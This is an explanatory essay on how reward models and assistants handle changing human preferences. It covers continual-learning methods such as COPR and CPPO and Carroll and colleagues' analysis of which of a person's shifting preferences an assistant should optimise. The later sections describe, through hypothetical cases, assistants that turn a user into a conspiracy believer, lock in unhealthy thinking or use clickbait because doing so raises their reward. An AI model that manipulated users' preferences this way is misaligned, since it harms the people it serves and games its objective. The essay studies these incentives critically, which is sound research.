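Training a reward model on a new preference can also damage what it has learned about unrelated ones, because it stores everything it has learned in the same weights. An assistant that keeps written notes can instead replace "Coke" with "Sprite" and leave every other note alone.

### Four ways to use new data

Developers rarely collect all their feedback at once. Anthropic, for its 2022 assistant, and Meta, for Llama 2 in 2023, gathered it in regular batches. When a new batch arrives, a developer has four main options:

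- Retrain from the original language model on old and new comparisons together.
- Continue training the latest model on the new comparisons alone.
- Continue training, but replay a small sample of old comparisons alongside the new ones.
- Continue training, but add a penalty that grows as the model departs from its earlier version.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) report in *CPPO* that Anthropic periodically retrained on both new and historical data. They object that this takes a lot of computation and that privacy concerns may prevent developers from keeping old data. Retraining on everything also gives outdated comparisons full weight unless the developer discounts them by age.

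A new batch can shift a reward model even if nobody's preferences have changed. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the best-fitting scores depend on which answers people compared. Suppose raters choose a blunt answer over a cautious one 60 per cent of the time, and over a flattering one just as often, but choose the cautious answer over the flattering one 80 per cent of the time. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three figures. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives the blunt and cautious answers the same score. If the assistant then stops producing flattering answers, the next batch compares only the other two, and fitting that batch puts the blunt answer's score 0.41 higher. Munos and colleagues instead train a model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one raters will choose, so its prediction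 for one pair does not have to fit the others.

### When a model should lose an old lesson

In catastrophic forgetting, training on newer data makes a model lose something it had learned. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the loss of general abilities by how far training lowers a model's average score on benchmarks unrelated to the preference data. For example, a model might become tactful but get worse at arithmetic, a skill its users still want.

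The loss of an old preference is harder to judge, because a model should lose preferences that people have abandoned. Researchers in continual learning, the study of training on a sequence of datasets, usually count losing an old preference as a failure. For example, *LifeAlign* (2025) directs training towards new or uncertain preferences while preserving established ones.

Suppose answers to the café owner can be honest or dishonest about the risk, and blunt or cautious in tone. From 1,000 comparisons, a reward model has learned to give 1 point for honesty and 1 for bluntness. In half of the comparisons, the answers differed only in honesty, and raters chose the honest one 73 per cent of the time. In the other half, the answers differed only in tone, and raters chose the blunt one 73 per cent of the time.

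A new dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between a blunt answer and a cautious one, both honest, and raters choose the cautious one 73 per cent of the time. The reward model learned from earlier data to prefer blunt answers, and it should now reverse that preference. It should keep its preference for honesty, because the paired answers are equally honest and so provide no evidence about it.

| Training data or method | Points for honesty | Points for bluntness | Predicted share choosing the cautious answer |
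|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons only | 1 | −1.00 | 73% |
| All old and new comparisons | 1 | −0.31 | 58% |
| New comparisons and 50 old ones | 1 | −0.94 | 72% |
| New comparisons and a penalty | 1 | −0.38 | 59% |

The replayed sample has 25 comparisons of each kind, and the penalty adds 0.05 times the squared change in each score to the average loss. Honesty's score stays at one point in every row because this simple model has a separate number for each quality. A neural network does not, so training on tone could also weaken its preference for honesty, and the new data would not restore it. The 25 replayed comparisons about honesty would help preserve that preference, but the 25 about tone barely slow the reversal of the tone preference.

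A standard test could show severe forgetting even though the model rewards honesty as much as before. Suppose the old test set compares honest, blunt answers with dishonest, cautious ones. The original model scores the honest answer 2 points higher, which matches raters choosing it 88 per cent of the time. After training on the new data alone, that lead is 1 − 1 = 0, and the model's accuracy drops from 88 per cent to chance.

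When the two answers in a comparison differ in only one quality, the developer can tell which preference has changed. If the new dataset had instead compared honest, blunt answers with dishonest, cautious ones, raters who kept choosing the cautious answers might have disliked the blunt tone or might no longer have cared about the truth. The developer could find out by repeating some of the old honesty comparisons with comparable raters. If they still choose the honest answer when the tone is the same, the reward model should keep what it learned about honesty.

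### COPR, step by step

Continual optimal policy regularisation (COPR), from Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *COPR*, trains a language model on a sequence of preference datasets without a separate reward model. It has four steps:

1. Raters rank $J$ answers to a prompt from worst to best, and the answer in place $j$ gets the score $A_j = (2j-J-1)/J$. With two answers, the scores are −0.5 and +0.5.
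2. The algorithm multiplies the previous model's probability for each answer by $e^{A_j/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one over the ranked answers. These are the target probabilities.
3. Training adjusts the model until its own relative probabilities for those answers match the targets.
4. For a stored sample of prompts from earlier datasets, the algorithm also penalises the model for departing from the targets it calculated at the time.

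Suppose the previous model favours the blunt café answer over the cautious one by 70 to 30, the new raters prefer the cautious one, and $\beta$ is 1. The new target for the cautious answer is then 54 per cent, and training stops raising its probability once it gets there. DPO has no such stopping point because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers widens. Replaying the same few old comparisons can therefore exaggerate the preferences they record.

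A longer account of the method, also titled *COPR* (2024), adjusts the penalty's weight automatically. For each earlier dataset, it measures the model's average distance from the old targets when new training begins. The weight then grows when the distance is above this starting level and shrinks when it is below.

This rule works poorly when raters reverse a judgement. If the stored sample includes the café prompt with its old target of 70 per cent blunt, the new data pull the model towards 46 per cent while the penalty pulls it back towards 70. With many reversals in the sample, the penalty's weight would keep growing until the old preferences outweighed the new ones. In the peer-reviewed version of *COPR*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that new training often contradicts the old constraints, but they classify this conflict as catastrophic forgetting. Their method has no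 step for withdrawing an old preference.

The 2024 experiments trained Llama-7B on three tasks in turn: answering questions, summarising Reddit posts and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The replay methods kept 5 per cent of the earlier data. Automated judges scored the answers from 0 to 1. Forgetting is the drop from an earlier task's best score to its final score, averaged over the earlier tasks.

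| Method | Average final score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all data | 0.786 | Not reported |
| COPR | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| DPO with replay | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| COPR without the penalty for old prompts | 0.700 | 0.054 |

COPR forgot slightly more than DPO, so its advantage came from learning the tasks better. The penalty clearly helped, and so did a larger memory. Forgetting fell from 0.041 when the memory held 1 per cent of the old data to 0.019 when it held 10 per cent. But a low forgetting score can also mean that a model learned little. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, had a forgetting score of only 0.013 but an average final score of 0.736. It also trained only on the preferred answers, which may explain part of the difference.

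None of the three tasks requires the model to reverse a judgement it learned in another. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can keep several skills at once, and a method that could never unlearn an outdated preference would not score lower for it.

### Protecting only the answers that still score well

CPPO, a method by Zhang, Lei and colleagues, applies to the reinforcement learning stage. It gives each answer the language model generates two weights, one for learning and one for retention. CPPO raises both weights for answers that are probable and high-scoring. It lowers both for answers that are improbable and low-scoring, which it treats as noise. For answers that are probable or high-scoring but not both, it raises the learning weight and lowers the retention weight.

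CPPO leaves more room than COPR for new preferences to replace old ones. If an assistant often gives blunt answers and the updated reward model scores them low, CPPO stops preserving them. However, its derivation assumes that the old and new reward models roughly agree on old prompts. That assumption would fail in a case like the one Zhang and colleagues use to motivate the method, the COVID-19 pandemic, when policies and public attitudes shifted from one stage to the next.

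The reward model also has to learn the change before CPPO can act on it. In the experiments, the researchers trained a reward model on summaries of posts about relationships, then on summaries from other forums. Its accuracy on the relationship posts fell from 74.4 to 69.7 per cent with ordinary training, but only to 72.0 per cent with a penalty on changes to important weights. Accuracy on the new forums was nearly the same, at 75.0 per cent with ordinary training and 74.8 per cent with the penalty.

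The penalty helped here because the change of topic was no reason to discard the old judgements. If raters had changed their minds about relationship posts, the same penalty would have made the reward model slower to learn their new judgements.

### What sequential DPO forgets

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer simply continues training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another, in both orders, using four public datasets. They trained only small sets of added weights, equal to about 1 per cent of the model, and each stage used the previous stage's model as its reference.

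The researchers compared the model after every stage with the original model. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out comparisons on which training had increased the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, so 50 per cent is neutral. Each pair of figures in the table gives the accuracy before and after the second stage.

| Dataset | Order of training | First objective | Second objective |
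|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% → 61.4% | 38.1% → 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% → 55.4% | 41.1% → 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, then coherent | 86.1% → 80.1% | 51.2% → 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, then verbose | 66.0% → 57.0% | 45.3% → 83.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% → 95.9% | 51.4% → 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3% → 57.4% | 73.5% → 95.4% |
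| UltraFeedback | Following instructions, then honest | 85.1% → 87.8% | 84.3% → 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Honest, then following instructions | 82.4% → 84.1% | 85.8% → 87.9% |

The model lost part of the first objective in five of the eight runs, but never all of it. With UltraFeedback, performance improved on both objectives. Training on instruction-following alone had already raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3 per cent, which suggests the two sets of labels reward much the same answers.

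The losses on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, are closer to the honesty example. Training on either objective alone pushed accuracy on the other below 50 per cent, so the two objectives conflict. Yet the researchers found no comparisons with reversed labels, and less than 1 per cent of the prompts overlapped. No rater had withdrawn an earlier judgement, so the data did not justify forgetting any.

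Averages can hide such losses. When training on PKU-SafeRLHF moved from helpfulness to harmlessness, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 10 points, even though the average margin by which the model favoured the more helpful answer doubled. Some comparisons gained a great deal while many others got worse. On HH-RLHF, with the same training order, only 39 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons improved, and the largest losses were among those the model had been most confident about.

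Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the second stage worked directly against the first. They compared the directions in which the two objectives would change the weights and found them almost perpendicular in every run. With 84 million trainable weights, though, even unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The result is evidence against direct opposition, but it doesn't identify the cause. Possible causes include gradual drift, a stronger signal in one dataset than the other, and the absence of old examples during the second stage.

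### Updating the replay memory

Replay would supply the missing old examples, but stored comparisons can go out of date. *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift* (2021) gives the example of a recommender system whose stored records become invalid when preferences change. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) updates the stored examples after such a change, because outdated ones misdirect training. Its benchmarks are images, many artificially altered to simulate drift, so they do not show how well the approach works for human judgements.

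In the honesty example, the developer could ask current raters to answer the 50 stored comparisons again. If the 25 answers about honesty stay about the same and the 25 about tone reverse, the developer can keep the old labels for honesty and replace those for tone. Replay would then protect honesty without slowing the change in tone. A swing from 73 to 27 per cent would be clear even in a sample this small.

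### Inferring a new reward without retraining

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* avoids retraining altogether. It trains a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on choices by many people with different preferences. To predict which of two options a new person will prefer, the model takes as input a few of that person's comparisons, followed by the new pair. Its weights stay fixed, so adapting to one person cannot erase what it learned from others.

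The paper argues that choices alone are not enough for this. Its proof is for a simplified one-layer transformer that codes each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies that number by the difference between the options' features, averages the results and applies a fixed linear rule.

Suppose the options differ by one unit of a single quality, and the person's score for that quality is $\theta$. The average is then $\tanh(\theta/2)$, which is 0.46 when $\theta$ is 1 and 0.91 when $\theta$ is 3, so tripling the strength of the preference less than doubles the average. Even with unlimited examples, a linear rule that is right for the weaker preference estimates the stronger one as 1.96 instead of 3, and predicts that the person will choose their favourite 88 per cent of the time instead of 95.

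The obstacle, though, is the linear rule. The choices contain enough information, since anyone who knows the Bradley-Terry formula can convert a share of 95 per cent back into a score difference of 3. The proof therefore does not support the paper's broader claim that adapting from choices alone is impossible "even with expressive transformer architectures".

Response times help because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. The paper models a decision as evidence that accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other. If $d$ is the score difference, $z$ the choice and $t$ the response time, then

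$$d = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

In the example, the average response time falls from 0.231 units to 0.151 as $d$ rises from 1 to 3. Dividing the average choice by twice the average time gives 1 when $d$ is 1 and 3 when $d$ is 3. This ratio is proportional to the preference, so a linear rule can use it.

In simulations with preferences unlike those in training, using response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69.4 to 87.5 per cent. For familiar preferences, accuracy fell from 92.5 to 90.5 per cent. The researchers also used 42 people's real food choices, treating some of the people as a new group. With 16 examples, accuracy for that group rose from 63.1 to 70.5 per cent.

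The formula requires average response times, which the theory obtains by assuming that several people with the same preferences answer the same question. It also assumes that people answer faster when their preference is stronger, so a tired rater who rushes and always picks the shorter answer would appear to have a very strong preference for it.

The choice of examples also matters. If a person's examples never vary in honesty, the average for honesty across those examples is zero, and a rule that treats each quality separately will predict that the person does not care about honesty. To avoid this, the developer would have to include some comparisons about honesty, which amounts to replay within the input.

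### Following values through nine centuries

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests algorithms on real changes in values. It uses Llama 3 models fine-tuned on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st as stand-ins for people of those times. In its PG-Follow task, an algorithm receives preference data from each century in turn and must match that century's values.

To compute the score, the researchers ask each model questions about morality and worldviews and summarise its answers as 19 numbers. For each century, they calculate the cosine similarity between the trained model's numbers and those of the century's stand-in, then add up the results. A perfect match in all nine centuries would score 9. Only the current century counts at each step, so forgetting the values of earlier centuries doesn't lower a model's score, whereas it does on COPR's benchmark.

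The simplest methods, which the researchers call lifelong algorithms, rerun RLHF or DPO at every step. The iterative version continues from the previous step's model, while the independent version restarts from the original model.

| Method | With RLHF | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the last model | 3.58 | 7.03 |
| Start afresh each century | 4.28 | 6.91 |
| Start afresh and extrapolate the trend | 6.75 | 6.62 |

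Starting over worked better with RLHF and slightly worse with DPO. The method in the last row extends the trend in past preference data two steps ahead. With RLHF, it did much better than the lifelong algorithms, even though the task required only keeping up with changing preferences. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to greater stability, since some methods damaged the model's ability to follow instructions and their scores collapsed.

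They describe the results as exploratory and report that their historical models have limited ability to reflect how values changed. Many of the 19 numbers are likelihoods, which cannot be negative, so even rather different sets of values can have a high cosine similarity. The main results also omit a model that never updates, so readers cannot tell from a score of 7 out of 9 how much of the match came from following the changes and how much from values the centuries shared.

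## Which of a person's successive preferences to optimise

The scores in ProgressGym and HorizonBench (Li and colleagues) are fair only if the latest preference is the one to serve. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption and ask what a system should maximise when a person's preferences change over time and the system's own actions can change them.

### Rewards that depend on a state of mind

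A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a system that makes a series of decisions. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The best policy has the highest expected total reward.

A Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds the person's cognitive state, $\theta$, which covers everything in their mind that affects how they score a step. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the transition probabilities cover both the world and the mind:

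$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

An action $a_t$ can therefore change both what happens next and how the person will judge it. The definition of a cognitive state is deliberately broad. In the café example, raters who read about closures and began to prefer the warning would have entered a new cognitive state, even though their values stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues defend this breadth on practical grounds, arguing that current reward-learning methods can't separate values from beliefs, moods or hunger, so a change in any of them can change the learned reward function.

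Their main example is Bob, whose assistant can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them once makes him a believer, and he returns to his original outlook after any step in which the assistant does nothing. He scores the two actions as follows.

| Bob's outlook | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

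These scores also apply to situations Bob is not in. With his original outlook, he wants the assistant to withhold the material even if he later becomes a believer, but as a believer he wants to see it even if he later stops believing.

Over ten steps, the original Bob scores doing nothing at 100 and constant exposure at −1,000, while the believer scores them at −1,000 and 1,000. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, and Bob's case meets this definition.

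### Why a fuller description of the state does not help

Recording Bob's outlook as part of the state and using one reward function throughout doesn't settle which of his preferences to optimise. The function must still assign a single number to showing conspiracy theories to Bob while he is a believer. Bob the believer would choose 100, and the original Bob would choose −100. Using 100 gives authority to whoever Bob is at the time, while using −100 gives it to the original Bob.

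Carroll and colleagues also prove that an ordinary MDP can represent the problem once someone has decided how to score whole histories. The state stores the full history, and the agent receives the entire score as reward at the end. A single reward function can therefore express any choice of whose evaluation counts, but the developer still has to make that choice.

They compare eight possible answers. Most of them add up a score for each step,

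$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{?}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, and differ in which cognitive state replaces the question mark.

### Judging each moment as it happens

Real-time reward evaluates each step using $\theta_t$, the person's cognitive state at that step. The rationale is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over a long period roughly optimise real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

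For Bob, the first exposure loses 100 points and every later one gains 100, while doing nothing gains 10 a step. Exposure has the higher total from the third step onwards. Over ten steps it totals 800 points, compared with 100 for doing nothing, so the best policy is to turn Bob into a believer and keep him one.

A defender of real-time reward could object that if the original Bob is so strongly opposed, he should score the first exposure much lower. To prevent it, he would have to score it below −800 over ten steps and below −8,900 over a hundred. But the believer could raise his own scores in response, and each would keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's.

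This dispute does not arise in another example, where the person prefers the same action before and after being influenced. Suppose they score inaction at 5 and influence at 0 beforehand, then inaction at 25 and influence at 20 afterwards. They prefer inaction by 5 points both times. Yet ten steps of inaction earn 50 in real-time reward, while influencing the person on every step but the last earns 185, because influence moves them into a state where all the scores are higher. Choosing influence would make sense if the scores measured happiness on a common scale, but with learned rewards, a 20 from one outlook may not be worth more than a 5 from another.

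Myopic reward counts only the current step, judged by the person's current cognitive state. The idea is that a system that ignores future reward can't gain by changing future preferences. This protects the original Bob, because a first exposure scores −100 while doing nothing scores 10.

Clickbait shows that a myopic system can still change its users. A misleading headline brings the highest immediate reward from a trusting reader but leaves them disillusioned, which lowers later rewards. The myopic system chooses the headline because it ignores those later rewards, so it changes the reader without gaining from the change. Planning further ahead would avoid this failure, but it can give the system a reason to influence readers in other ways.

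### Judging from the end or the beginning

Final reward scores every step using $\theta_H$, the cognitive state at the end. The argument for it is that people often judge better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues compare it to RLHF, because raters score an answer after reading all of it. The comparison is loose, since it depends on treating reading an answer as a process that can change the rater's preferences.

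Final reward constrains the assistant even less than real-time reward does in Bob's case. Real-time reward at least subtracts 100 points for the first exposure. Under final reward, a single exposure scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10, because the exposure makes Bob a believer and is then scored by the preferences he has as a believer.

Initial reward uses $\theta_0$, the person's cognitive state at the start. If later preferences never count, the system seems to have no reason to alter them. A developer who learns a user's reward model once and then optimises it over long conversations does something similar.

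The result can be reward lock-in, in which the system holds a person to the preferences they had at the start. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging them, although he would later have come to question them. If Bob believes conspiracy theories when the assistant learns his preferences, the best policy under those preferences is to keep showing him such theories. If he happened to recover his original outlook, the assistant would turn him back into a believer.

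Periodic retraining, which a developer might take from the previous section as a remedy, doesn't reliably end the lock-in. If the assistant has kept Bob a believer, he will give the same feedback the next time it asks.

Optimising initial reward can also change the preference being optimised. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He doesn't pursue it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lived as a poet, he would find he disliked it.

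If the assistant optimises Derek's initial ambition, its best policy is to encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him forever. In the model, the later Derek scores each step of this life at −10. If the ambitious Derek would have scored each step at +10, ten steps add 100 to the assistant's objective, even though the later Derek would score them at −100 in total. The assistant gains nothing from Derek's change of heart, which happens because living the life he wanted makes him stop wanting it.

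### Judging by what would have happened anyway

Several objectives use the natural development of a person's preferences as a baseline. This baseline is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states that would result if the system always did nothing. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution.

Natural-shifts reward scores each step with the reward functions the person would have had at that time without the system, weighted by their probability. If Charlie would have had a 70 per cent chance of rejecting his unhealthy thoughts by the twentieth step, his more critical evaluation gets 70 per cent of the weight at that step. This reduces the lock-in, so if Bob starts as a believer, the assistant stops showing him conspiracy theories after one step, because he would have recovered on his own by then.

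Derek's case is a counterexample to the natural-shifts objective too. Left alone, he would never have tried the poet's life, so he would have kept his ambition. Optimising for that ambition pushes him into a life he comes to dislike.

Constrained real-time reward closes this gap by maximising real-time reward only among policies that leave the natural development of preferences unchanged. This protects both Bob and Derek, but it also prevents the system from helping anyone change. A chatbot that freed Charlie from his unhealthy thoughts a month early would violate the constraint, even if he welcomed the help both before and after. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy this objective selects is inaction.

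The baseline is also hard to define. For a social media feed, "doing nothing" could mean showing posts in date order, showing random posts or having no platform at all. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction and concede that this is somewhat arbitrary. With a different baseline, the same feed could count as influence. Natural development isn't necessarily good either, since Charlie might have got worse without the assistant.

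### Picking one judge or requiring agreement

Privileged reward scores everything with one chosen reward function, $R_{\theta^*}$. It suits a developer who is convinced that a particular evaluation is correct, such as what the person would want if they were better informed. The objective is good if the choice of reward function is good, but the formula doesn't specify how to choose. A developer who privileged Derek's ambition would still end up changing him.

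A case with the same scores as Bob's shows how much depends on that choice. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once energised, she wants to be nudged even at times when she is tired.

Many people would side with the original Bob and the energised Diana. But the two cases have the same states, actions, probabilities and rewards, so a formula that uses only these must treat them alike. A system that optimises real-time reward nudges Diana and turns Bob into a believer, while one that optimises natural-shifts reward leaves both alone. Privileged reward can treat the cases differently only because a developer decides which outlook to privilege in each.

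The eighth objective, ParetoUD, tries to avoid taking sides. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if every reachable reward function scores it at least as high as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ as judged from $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of inaction. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects a Pareto-efficient one, meaning no other passing policy is better by one evaluation and at least as good by all the rest.

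This works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three think that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the assistant to encourage either career, but gives no basis for choosing between them. Carroll and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily, so an arbitrary choice could determine Taylor's career.

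In Bob's case, only inaction passes. The original Bob scores ten steps of inaction at 100 points. Replacing one of those steps with an exposure would lower the score to −10, and further exposures would lower it more. The believer's strong objection to inaction makes no difference, because inaction always ties with itself and so passes. By the same arithmetic, Diana stays on the couch.

The preferences a person would have in any one cognitive state the system could bring about can veto a course of action, however slightly they oppose it and however much it would benefit the person by their preferences in other states. This includes states that only manipulation could produce. A more capable system may be able to produce more of these states, and so may face more vetoes.

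The table shows the best policy under each objective for Bob, Derek and the headline reader. Bob starts with his original outlook and has at least three steps ahead, and the headline reader's case covers two steps.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Reader of headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Expose him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Myopic reward | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
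| Final reward | Expose him | Encourage him until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Natural-shifts reward | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen outlook | Depends on the chosen outlook | Depends on the chosen outlook |
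| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid harm in all three cases, but only by picking the action that counts as doing nothing.

### How far the examples reach

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. A developer has to either accept a system that often does nothing or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

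Each of the eight objectives has at least one counterexample, which is enough to refute the claim that it gives the right answer in every case. But the examples contain no human data and can't show how often an objective would fail in use. The researchers chose the rewards themselves, and they say that a reader may object to their judgements about which policies are undesirable.

The choice of objective also matters more for some systems than for others. If a user's evaluations stay the same whatever the assistant does, seven of the eight objectives select the same policies, provided that the privileged evaluation is the user's own. The eighth, myopic reward, may select different policies because it doesn't plan ahead. An assistant that books train tickets is probably close to this case, while a companion chatbot that someone talks to every evening is probably far from it.

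No theorem rules out a ninth objective. The closest thing to a general argument is that the model treats Bob and Diana alike, but that depends on what the model leaves out. Conspiracy theories mislead Bob, while a nudge doesn't mislead Diana, and a model that recorded this difference would no longer treat them alike. DR-MDPs also can't directly record whether a person objects to being changed, because each reward function scores actions and their outcomes, not the change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, but reply that nobody could collect everything relevant in an open-ended setting such as social media. That is plausible, but small examples can't settle a claim about practice.

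One compromise is to average the evaluations. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that people facing choices that will change them should weight the values of their past, present and future selves. The original Bob rates exposure 110 points a step worse than inaction, and the believer rates it 200 points better. A fixed average favours exposure unless the original Bob gets more than about 65 per cent of the weight, so with equal weights he would become a believer. Diana's numbers are the same, so any fixed weights that stop Bob's conversion would also keep her on the couch. Carroll and colleagues add that choosing the weights afresh at each decision could make the plan inconsistent.

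Later work has moved away from the search for a single objective. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose regulating how AI systems affect the development of preferences, instead of choosing which preferences to satisfy. They want that development to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation, and something the person endorses on reflection. They also divide preferences into coexisting layers, from passing wants to goals, identity and lasting values. On this view, Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food and later ordered some, may not have changed. A passing want may have conflicted with a commitment she still holds.

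These criteria could also distinguish Bob from Diana, because only Bob's new outlook rests on false information. Someone still has to judge what counts as being well informed or endorsing a preference on reflection. *Moral Change or Noise?* similarly leaves developers to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study lock-in across whole populations with equations and simulations. Each simulated user has an assistant whose picture of the user's values is a discounted average of their past values. At every step, the assistant pulls the user a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards this picture, and experience pulls them a fraction $w$ of the way towards the values that best suit current conditions. The picture itself moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the user's present values. If the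 best-suited values move by $v$ per step, and one ignores chance and the influence of other people, these rules imply that the user eventually trails them by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Suppose $v = 0.01$ and $w = 0.1$. Without an assistant, the user trails by 0.1. With an assistant that has $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$ (a discount factor of 0.95), the user trails by 0.5. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 reduces the gap to 0.14. If the assistant never updates its estimate of the user's preferences, the user follows only a third of the movement and the gap keeps growing.

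Faster updating therefore weakens lock-in in this model. But the model assumes the assistant's pull, so it can't show whether real assistants exert one. It also measures success by how well values suit current conditions. By that standard, Bob would do well to become a believer if everyone around him already was one.

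## Systems that change the preferences they learn from

An assistant can change its users' preferences and then learn from the changed preferences. People get used to what the assistant does, and their new answers become training data that seem to confirm its earlier choices.

Suppose 55 per cent of users prefer the blunt answer in the café example. An assistant trained on their comparisons, with the same settings as in the first section, is blunt 88 per cent of the time. Suppose also that users adapt to the answers they receive, so that between rounds of training the share who prefer bluntness moves a tenth of the way towards the share of answers that are blunt. After the first round, 58 per cent of users prefer bluntness, and the retrained assistant is blunt 97 per cent of the time. After three rounds, 66 per cent of users prefer bluntness.

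The developer might conclude that the first model had detected a growing taste. But if the share had started at 45 per cent, the same process would have lowered it to 34 per cent, and the data would have seemed to support a cautious assistant just as strongly. To find out how much of the change the assistant caused, the developer needs a comparison, such as a random group of users who don't use it.

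### Influence compared with inaction

By the definition in the previous section, a policy influences a person if their preferences develop differently from how they would if the system always did nothing. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive when every policy that is best under it influences the person. If $\theta_t$ is the person's cognitive state at step $t$, this means that

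$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi^*) \neq \mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every best policy } \pi^*$$

If two policies tie for best and only one of them changes the person's preferences, there is no influence incentive, but training might still produce that policy.

A system can influence people's preferences without gaining anything from it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards only randomness. The best policy acts at random, which may happen to change people's preferences. A narrower definition by Everitt and colleagues would exclude this case, because controlling their preferences would not increase the system's reward. The broader definition includes such side effects, but also welcome influence, such as a tutoring program that gets a pupil to enjoy algebra.

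The baseline is harder to interpret when people already use the system every day. The comparison starts from a person's present state of mind, which earlier use may have shaped. If a feed turned someone into a conspiracy theorist last year and they would now remain one without it, then by this definition a feed that keeps them one has no influence. Switching a system off can also change people, such as those who rely on it for company. And if only one person stops using it, their friends' opinions still reflect what the system shows those friends. Carroll and colleagues advise particular caution about influence where inaction is hard to define, but the baseline remains unclear in those cases.

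Showing people random content may not be a neutral substitute for inaction. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) studies biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they already lean towards and away from content they dislike. It cites a 2019 proof by Hazla and colleagues that, under this model, a population seeing the same random content will almost surely polarise in the long run. If random content were the baseline, a recommender that kept people moderate would count as influencing them.

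### Why planning further ahead can reward influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about systems that maximise real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's preferences at that step. The theorem covers models with finitely many situations and no chance events. The person starts with one reward function and acquires a second if the system takes a particular action, after which they never change back. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, a long enough planning horizon creates an influence incentive. The proof runs roughly as follows:

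1. Take a policy that changes the person as soon as possible and then earns the higher average reward.
2. Bringing about the change may cost reward, but it takes a fixed number of steps, so the cost is limited.
3. Afterwards, the policy gains on any policy that leaves the person alone, by at least some fixed amount per step on average.
4. The total gain keeps growing with the horizon while the cost stays the same, so the gain eventually exceeds the cost.

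If a system loses 1,000 points in the first step by changing a user and gains one extra point in every later step, changing the user is the better plan for any horizon longer than 1,001 steps. A larger initial loss would only lengthen the horizon needed. In Bob's case, where the loss was small compared with the later gains, three steps were enough.

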